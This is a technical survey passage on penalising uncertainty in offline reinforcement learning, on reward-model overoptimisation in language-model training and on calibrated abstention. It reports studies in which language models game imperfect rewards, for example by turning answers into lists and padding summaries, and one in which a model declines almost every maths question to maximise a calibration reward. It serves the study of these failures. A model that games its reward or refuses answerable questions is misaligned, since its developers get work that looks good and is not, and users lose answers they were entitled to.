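Researchers test most of these methods on D4RL, a benchmark from 2020. Its best-known tasks use three simulated robots, and the score is 0 for random actions and 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from one partly trained policy, "mixed" data from everything an agent recorded while training, and "medium-expert" data mostly from a partly trained and a fully trained policy. The table averages scores over the three robots. "Copying" trains a policy to imitate the actions in the data without using the rewards.

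| Data | Copying | Q-learning, no penalty | Learned model, no penalty | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| Medium | 23.9 | −0.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 60.5 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 1.0 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 40.5 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 1.1 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 90.7 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that Q-learning without the penalty was nearly useless on every dataset except the random one. MOPO did best on varied data, and CQL did best on narrow data, where a model of the environment has less to learn from.

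CQL's margin over older methods is less certain than its paper suggests. For the two-legged robot on medium-expert data, the paper reports a score of 98.7 for CQL and 11.3 for the best earlier method. But all five comparison scores in that row of the results table are identical to those in the row for mixed data, which looks like a copying error. Yu and colleagues, who took their figures from the same benchmark paper, report 66.6 for one of those methods.

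Penalties helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q\*bert, CQL scored 14,012 and the best alternative scored 384. With 10%, CQL scored 13,856 and the best alternative 8,624. On the game Asterix, CQL did better than the alternatives with 1% of the data but slightly worse than one of them with 10%.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether MOPO could learn a task that its data didn't show. They took a log of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and changed the reward to favour running at 30°. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. At 60°, it scored 841, less than half the best recorded run's score, and at 90° its score was negative. The penalty therefore made the agent more reliable, but only on tasks fairly close to the recorded ones.

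All these policies ran in the simulator that produced the log, so the tests don't show how an agent would cope if the environment changed, for instance if a joint wore out.

### Whether better tuning explains the gains

*A Minimalist Approach* pointed out that new forms of pessimism came bundled with many other changes, such as different network architectures. ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), kept the basic design of TD3+BC, added design choices from later work and became a strong baseline under different tuning budgets. Much of the apparent progress after 2021 may therefore have come from these design choices. But ReBRAC still penalises departures from the logged data, so its success isn't evidence against pessimism.

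The model-based methods are also fairly similar. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts several of them in one framework, which lets a developer combine MOPO's penalty with another method's rule for ending a simulated run when the models' predictions disagree.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that the way a method turns values into a policy often matters more than the value estimate, as does the policy's behaviour in states it meets only in deployment. A value penalty gives little help with these new states. As Kumar and colleagues point out, every state used to train the Q-function comes from the log, but a small mistake in deployment can take the agent to a state that the log doesn't contain.

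Recent papers mostly try to make the penalty more selective:

- Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the recorded rewards over several steps before relying on an estimated value. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded policy, and they report less excessive pessimism and better D4RL scores than single-step methods.
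- Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, predict a whole distribution of returns and lower its poorly estimated tails more than its middle. They tested this on one simulated inventory problem.
- Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, add noise to recorded actions and lower the target by the squared distance from the original. With too little noise, distant actions stay overrated, but too much noise blurs the recorded actions together and can cause overestimates far from the data.
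- Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shift the actions used in training towards a higher lower bound, which is the mean of two Q-functions minus half their difference. With estimates of 9 and 5, this gives $7 - 2 = 5$, so the bound is just the smaller estimate. They report that the shift improves TD3+BC.

All four papers report gains for their own methods. The history of TD3+BC is a reason to wait for comparisons in which every method gets the same tuning.

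### Too much pessimism

An agent trained with too strong a penalty does little more than copy the actions in the log. If doctors rarely prescribed the dose that works best, the agent will rarely recommend it, even if the few patients who received it did very well. One symptom is a return close to the average in the log. Another is a predicted value far below the policy's true return, as happens with the version of CQL that only pushes values down.

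The agent can also perform worse than the behaviour in the log. On medium-expert data for the one-legged robot, copying the logged actions scored 111.9, using the learned model without a penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the log contains it. Neither result proves that the penalty was too strong, since narrow data may also have produced a poor model. But a per-step penalty can itself do harm when an episode can end early. If each step earns 1 and the penalty is 1.5, the agent gets a higher total by falling over at once than by walking.

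### Setting the penalty without trying the policy

The usual way to choose a penalty weight is to train a policy with each candidate value, run the policies, and see which gets the highest reward. For most of their D4RL results, Yu and colleagues tried four combinations of the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the length of the model-generated runs, and reported the best final score. Iwaki and Osogami tried five penalty strengths. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but in a hospital it means treating patients with every candidate policy, which offline learning was supposed to avoid.

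Choosing the best of several scores also exaggerates the result. Suppose four settings are equally good, individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, and each setting's score is an average of three runs. The highest-scoring setting will look about 7 points better than it is.

Some methods avoid a search for the right level of pessimism. Kumar and colleagues let training adjust $\alpha$ automatically on the robot tasks, though they fixed it by hand for Atari. Zhang, Huang and Zhang used the same level of pessimism in every environment. A fixed level removes the need for trials, but it may not suit a new problem.

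The alternative is to estimate each candidate's return from the log. *Importance sampling* gives more weight to recorded runs that the candidate policy would have been likely to produce. Jiang and Xie show how quickly this fails as runs get longer. If the policy that produced the log chose between two actions by coin toss, and the candidate always picks one particular action, only about one recorded run in a million follows the candidate for 20 steps, and the rest get zero weight.

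Training a Q-function to evaluate the candidate policy can need far less data than methods that use whole runs, because it uses single steps. But its training targets include estimated values for the actions the candidate would take, so it can overrate untried actions for the same reason the original training can. A penalty that is too weak may therefore look like an improvement in this evaluation, even though the evaluation is meant to detect that problem.

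Steier recommends measuring coverage before trying to improve on the recorded policy. If coverage is poor, the developer should report a range for the candidate policy's return instead of a single estimate, and delay deployment until more data are available.

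## Penalising uncertain reward estimates in language-model training

Unlike an agent that learns from a fixed log, a language model can generate new answers throughout training, but the reward for those answers is usually an estimate. People can't judge every answer, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgments, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only on texts like those that people judged, and training can lead the language model to write very different ones.

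### Why quality can fall while the score rises

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the first answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so an answer with a 2-point lead wins 88% of the time. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score.

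An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As optimisation continues, the language model produces texts less and less like the ones people compared to provide the reward model's training data. The reward model's errors are larger on these unfamiliar texts, and training favours the ones that the reward model overrates. This is called *overoptimisation*, a form of *reward hacking*. Q-learning on a fixed log has the same problem with actions that don't appear in the log.

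Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people and supplied the "gold" rewards. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and the original language model, the gold score followed

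$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

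### Staying close to the original model

The usual remedy is to penalise the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely at first and one scores a point higher, its share of their combined probability rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and to 99.995% with $\beta = 0.1$.

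In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out a more basic limitation of the KL penalty. It measures distance from the reference model, but the answers people compared to produce the reward model's training data often came from other models. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model and still write texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. The penalty also discourages changes that would clearly improve the answers.

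How far the policy can usefully move depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true rewards of different answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average reward by more than about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(pM)\}},$$

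where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ Gaussian draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, 100,000 comparisons justify a divergence of about 11.5 nats and a million justify 13.8, but the possible gain rises by only 10%.

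Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, but the theory doesn't account for this, so the fit supports the shape of the curve more than the exact limit. In the theory, the limit applies however the developer estimates the reward, so a penalty on uncertainty can't raise it. The penalty may still help the policy get closer to the limit without declining afterwards.

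### Combining several reward models

Penalising uncertainty requires estimating it, and most methods do this with an ensemble of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose three reward models give one answer 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and another 4.0, 0.5 and 3.5. The variances are 0.007 and 2.39.

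| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.67 | second |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.50 | first |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.00 | 1.47 | first |

The third rule selects the first answer whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.28. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, the means would grow tenfold and the variances a hundredfold, so the threshold would fall to 0.028. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, removes this dependence.

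The minimum has a different weakness. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt would not change how well it fits its training data. But the minimum would then never come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

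### Where the variance penalty comes from

The third rule can be derived from a worst-case argument. Suppose the reward for an answer has a Gaussian distribution $p$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence:

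$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

Moving a Gaussian down by $\delta$ without changing its width produces a divergence of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. The adversary therefore minimises $\mu - \delta + \beta\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = \sigma^2/\beta$, and substituting this back gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

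The adversary can't do better with another kind of distribution, because the general solution, $Q \propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, is this shifted Gaussian. The result matches the paper's formula, the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Subtracting half the variance therefore corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

The paper's other derivation is Bayesian, and it adds a term for uncertainty instead of subtracting one. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal and averages this over the possible rewards, which gives $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}] = \mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. Because the exponential is convex, a chance of a very high reward outweighs an equal chance of a very low one. In the example, the second answer would get 3.86. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism. A developer who trusted $p$ and wanted the highest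 expected reward would use the plain mean. The adversary represents the possibility that $p$ is wrong and that training will find answers whose rewards are overestimated under $p$.

For non-Gaussian distributions, the pessimistic reward is $-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. If each ensemble member's score is equally likely to be right, this approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. For the second answer with $\beta = 1$, it gives 1.52, close to the Gaussian figure of 1.47. With $\beta = 0.25$, it gives 0.77, but the Gaussian formula gives −2.11, far below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues recognise this problem but still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because they contain too little information about the rest of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%.

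Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two values needn't match. In practice, the two values probably shouldn't match. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main PPO experiments, and the formula gives $\lambda = 50$ for that weight. But they found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best for best-of-n, and they used $\lambda = 0.1$ in one PPO experiment.

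### Results with a simulated true reward

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold rewards. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models on about 46,000 comparisons, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they gave 25% of the comparisons the wrong label, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

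In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for single proxies. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance did not lead to overoptimisation, but scoring by the mean did when labels were noisy.

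Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent the remaining decline, with almost no loss of quality. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement between the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but by only 20% with a variance penalty. The variance penalty seems to have kept the policy among answers on which the proxies agreed.

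Ensembles of four and five proxies did about equally well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) further reduced the computing resources needed by giving one reward model three output layers. In its simulated test, this model reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models.

### Errors that every member shares

These ensemble members start from the same pretrained model, so they may make the same mistakes. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. They compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preferences.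 The third rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on new answers. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. On the Reddit task, a larger reward model preferred the best-of-n summary to one from the original language model in the following share of cases:

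| Reward used to choose the summary | Preferred to the original model's summary |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The mean usually did about as well as the more cautious rules, and the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules had a slight advantage with smaller reward models on this task. Different pretraining also helped under reinforcement learning, but the policy still exploited errors that all the members shared:

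- On the assistant task, about half the answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human comparisons.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

A variance penalty can't detect an error that all the ensemble members share. If each of the three reward models in the example added 2 points for a list, the mean and the minimum would both rise by 2, but the variance wouldn't change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the policy to regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

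### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise distance from familiar answers. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an *information bottleneck*. The model turns each answer into a Gaussian distribution over short vectors, draws a vector from it and computes the score from that vector alone. Training adds a penalty on the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard Gaussian. Passing on more information about the answer raises the penalty, so the model should keep only what helps to predict people's preferences.

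During reinforcement learning, the reward becomes

$$r(x) - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ is the answer's vector and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance from the original language model's answers, whose vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Unlike the ordinary KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the vector stays in a familiar region.

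Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The table shows how often answers from Llama 2 trained with both InfoRM and the distance penalty won, tied or lost against answers from other training methods. One set of prompts tested helpfulness and the other harmlessness.

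| Opponent | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 29.3% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 27.8% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% / 24.1% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 41.1% / 16.1% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5% / 37.8% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 33.8% / 14.9% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3% / 33.8% / 15.9% | 56.5% / 32.7% / 10.8% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2% / 47.6% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 44.5% / 16.3% |
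| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0% / 30.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 45.8% / 24.2% |

On helpfulness, most of the gain came from the bottleneck, and the distance penalty added little. The distance penalty helped more on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking. Without it, InfoRM didn't always beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5, another of the four models, InfoRM won 29.7% of the harmlessness comparisons against that baseline and lost 37.8%.

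The bottleneck also made the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar data. With Llama 2, it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on helpfulness comparisons like those used in training, but its accuracy on RewardBench, a different collection of comparisons, was 68.7%, up from 64.9%. The other three models gained between 1 and 2.3 points on RewardBench.

The distance from the original model's answers can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues measured the share of answers that lie improbably far from the original model's, and this share rose sharply when hacking began. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features weren't a reliable sign of hacking.

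Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism in InfoRM's vector space. But they measure distance from the original language model's answers rather than from the answers that people compared, so Eisenstein and colleagues' objection to the KL penalty also applies. The penalty lowers the right rewards only if the reward model is reliable on the original model's answers.

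### Pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Since the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the policy's probabilities imply a reward, and DPO fits this implied reward to people's choices. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

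where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

The loss constrains only the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose both answers start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls, but the probability of giving some other answer rises from 80% to 98.9%, and perhaps nobody has judged those other answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods overoptimise. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

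Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have guarantees similar to those for offline agents, which require good data only on the answers a good policy would give. But one version assumes that the compared answers came from the reference model, and another needs access to a model whose answers the data cover well. Developers often can't meet either condition, for example when they train a small model on answers from proprietary ones.

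*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that avoids both assumptions. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one copy of the language model on each, with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then takes the lowest probability that any copy gives to each answer and rescales these minimums to add up to one.

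Leaving out a correction that puts the copies on a common scale, suppose two copies give three possible answers these probabilities:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Second copy | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Average | 40% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Rescaled minimum | 67% | 11% | 22% |

B, the first copy's most likely answer, becomes the least likely overall because the second copy gives it only 5%. There are too many possible answers to compute the minimum for each one, so PEPO draws an answer from one copy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any copy gives that answer, divided by the probability from the copy that produced it. This takes 2.2 attempts on average in the example, and more when the copies' probabilities differ more. A faster version approximates the calculation one token at a time.

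Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a finite table of prompts and answers, not for neural networks. They report consistent improvements over DPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. The copies share the same pretraining, so they may also share errors, as the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments did.

### Evidence beyond simulated rewards

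A gold reward model is convenient because it can score millions of answers, but it may share the proxies' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxies and with a general language model not trained on them. Evaluation with the language model revealed more reward hacking, so a judge too similar to the proxies can make a penalty look more successful than it is.

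The main results from Miao and colleagues also depend on a single model, because GPT-4 both judged the answers and identified the hacked ones. Some earlier studies found that GPT-4's judgments agree well with people's on ordinary answers, but this may not hold for answers produced by heavy optimisation, where nobody has checked its judgments.

The increase in lists and the doubling of summary length are stronger evidence of a change in behaviour because they don't depend on a judge. Developers can easily track such statistics during training and compare them with those of the answers people preferred. But only people can confirm whether a penalty has made the answers better, and they should judge answers from late in training, when the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

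## Training language models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong

Questions that a language model's training data cover poorly can look ordinary. A question about Isaac Newton's date of birth differs from one about a village schoolteacher's only in the name, so a detector for unusual text would accept both, but the training data contain only Newton's. Which questions a model can answer reliably also varies from model to model, because a larger model may have learned facts that a smaller one has not.

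A model's own wrong answers show roughly where its knowledge ends, so developers don't need to collect outliers to find this boundary. The methods below use those wrong answers to teach the model either to abstain or to state low confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models invent answers partly because the usual grading rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q$, so it never does worse than abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random gets about three right and 997 wrong, and it ranks above a model that always answers "I don't know". Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers normally uses the same scores as rewards, so it trains models to guess.

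The remedy is to subtract $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Here $\lambda$ is the cost of an error, which plays much the same role as the penalty weight in earlier sections. The expected score for answering is then

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda,$$

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $\lambda = 3$, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when $\lambda = 1$ and loses 0.6 when $\lambda = 3$. This is Chow's rule with the rewards on a different scale.

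Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer are therefore equivalent to 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and to 1, 0.75 and 0. Researchers use all three forms, which are easier to compare by their threshold, $t$. In the first form, the penalty for a wrong answer is $\lambda = t/(1-t)$.

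The penalty favours abstaining on questions the model is likely to get wrong, but the model can do this only if its internal computation contains information about how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions

Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, a supervised method, in 2023. They ran a model on training questions with known answers and separated the questions it answered correctly from those it didn't. They then fine-tuned it to mark its answers as sure for the first group and unsure for the second.

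Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a reason why this kind of training works. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain 1,000 questions about people who were absent from the model's earlier training data. The model can't derive the answers from what it has already learned, so unless it memorises them, it can reduce its loss only by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. If the answers are confident dates, it learns to produce plausible dates for unfamiliar questions, whereas if they are all "I don't know", it learns to say that instead. In experiments with trivia and multiple-choice questions, the models' answers to new unfamiliar questions resembled the answers given to unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. Kang's earlier work on image classifiers found a similar drift towards a constant output, but the developer of a language model can choose that output.

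Fine-tuning a base model on expert answers to questions it can't answer may therefore teach it to make things up. A developer can avoid this by testing the model first and relabelling the questions it fails, but has to repeat the test for every new base model.

Labelling each question from a single attempt can cause over-refusal, where the model abstains on questions it should answer. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right on each question of a certain kind. One attempt per question would label about 40% of them "I don't know", although they are no harder than the rest. A model that learned to abstain at this rate would avoid about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions but lose about 24 right ones. Several attempts per question would give a better estimate of the model's chance of being right, which the developer could compare with a chosen threshold.

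Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported that the ability to decline questions carried over to datasets outside the training data. That is encouraging, but a model can decline more questions on a new subject without declining the ones it would get wrong.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can always answer and state its confidence, leaving a program to apply the threshold. Damani and colleagues trained models to do this with *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). As Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, restate it, the reward is

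$$y - (c - y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score.

If the model states confidence $c$ in an answer that is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is $q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so the best confidence to state is $q$. The expected reward is then $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, which rises with $q$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. At $q = 0.8$, the expected reward is 0.64 if the model states a confidence of 0.8 and 0.60 if it claims certainty.

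This reward can be derived by grading a model at every abstention threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. A model with confidence $c$ answers when $t$ is below $c$ and abstains otherwise. If threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns $\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$, exactly as in RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that every reward of this type that discourages both dishonest confidence and deliberate errors can be built this way, apart from fixed amounts added to the two rewards.

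They tested the confidence term by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with and without it on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that come with source texts. They removed two texts from each question, so some questions lacked one or both of the texts needed to answer them. On questions like those used in training, the model trained only to be right was 42.0% accurate, with an average confidence of 96.7%. The model trained with RLCR's reward was 41.7% accurate, with an average confidence of 47.8%, so it was much better calibrated.

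A model can also list several possible answers, with a confidence in each. Puri and colleagues extended RLCR so that a model gives three diagnoses for a patient, for example tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 when a model trained with ordinary RLCR answered three separate times. But the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%, so the method suits a doctor who will order further tests better than a system that acts on one answer.

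### When a wrong answer earns the most

RLCR's two terms must be balanced. If the reward depends only on calibration, a model can earn the maximum by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence, because it is then perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards to see whether models would exploit this.

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at two levels of difficulty. A deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0 under every rule. Pure log loss gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. "Log-1" adds 1 to the reward for a right answer, and the number in the label is the weight on the logarithms. "Brier-2" is RLCR's reward with the squared term doubled.

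| Reward | 25% chance of being right | 80% chance | An honest attempt pays better than a deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.56 | −0.50 | never, unless success is certain |
| Brier score alone | −0.19 | −0.16 | never, unless success is certain |
| Log-1 | −0.31 | 0.30 | above 65% |
| Brier-2 | −0.13 | 0.48 | above 50% |
| RLCR | 0.06 | 0.64 | always |

On hard mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B was right 0.08% of the time after training with log loss and 72.45% after training with Log-1. A second language model, used as a judge, found that the log-loss model openly declined to answer 99.8% of these questions. The grading counted refusals as wrong answers, so by refusing and stating an average confidence of about 0.6%, the model earned close to the maximum reward of 0.

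The 72.45% doesn't show that Log-1 is safe. Training the same model only for correctness gave 43.9% on these questions, but Tan and colleagues attribute irregular results for this model and dataset to a high rate of wrongly formatted answers. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed completely when trained with Log-1 on the same mathematics dataset. The next table shows its accuracy on all four tasks.

| Task | Trained for correctness only | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
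|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| HotpotQA with texts removed | 42.0% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both rewards did little damage where the model could be right about two-thirds of the time, and a great deal where it was right less than half the time. This fits the thresholds of 65% and 50%, since giving up earns more reward than trying on most questions in the lower two rows. Training doesn't always follow these incentives, though. Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, lost no accuracy with Log-1 on the third task, although only about 40% of its answers were right.

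Tan and colleagues give a simple test for a reward that already encourages honest confidence: when the stated confidence $c$ is close to zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes, since both earn 0. Brier-2 fails, because a right answer earns −1. Log-1 also fails, because $\ln c$ falls without bound as $c$ approaches zero. Reducing the weight on the logarithms from 1 to 0.19 and keeping confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 fixes Log-1. With this smaller weight, the researchers found no sign of the model giving up.

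They call this behaviour *confidence reward hacking*, but some of it looks like sensible abstention. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the HotpotQA questions with texts removed. Easy questions still had both texts the model needed, and hard ones had neither.

| Reward | Easy: right | Easy: abstains | Hard: right | Hard: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67% | 0% | 21% | 6% |
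| RLCR | 66% | 1% | 19% | 25% |
| Brier-2 | 65% | 3% | 14% | 53% |
| Log-1 | 63% | 7% | 11% | 66% |

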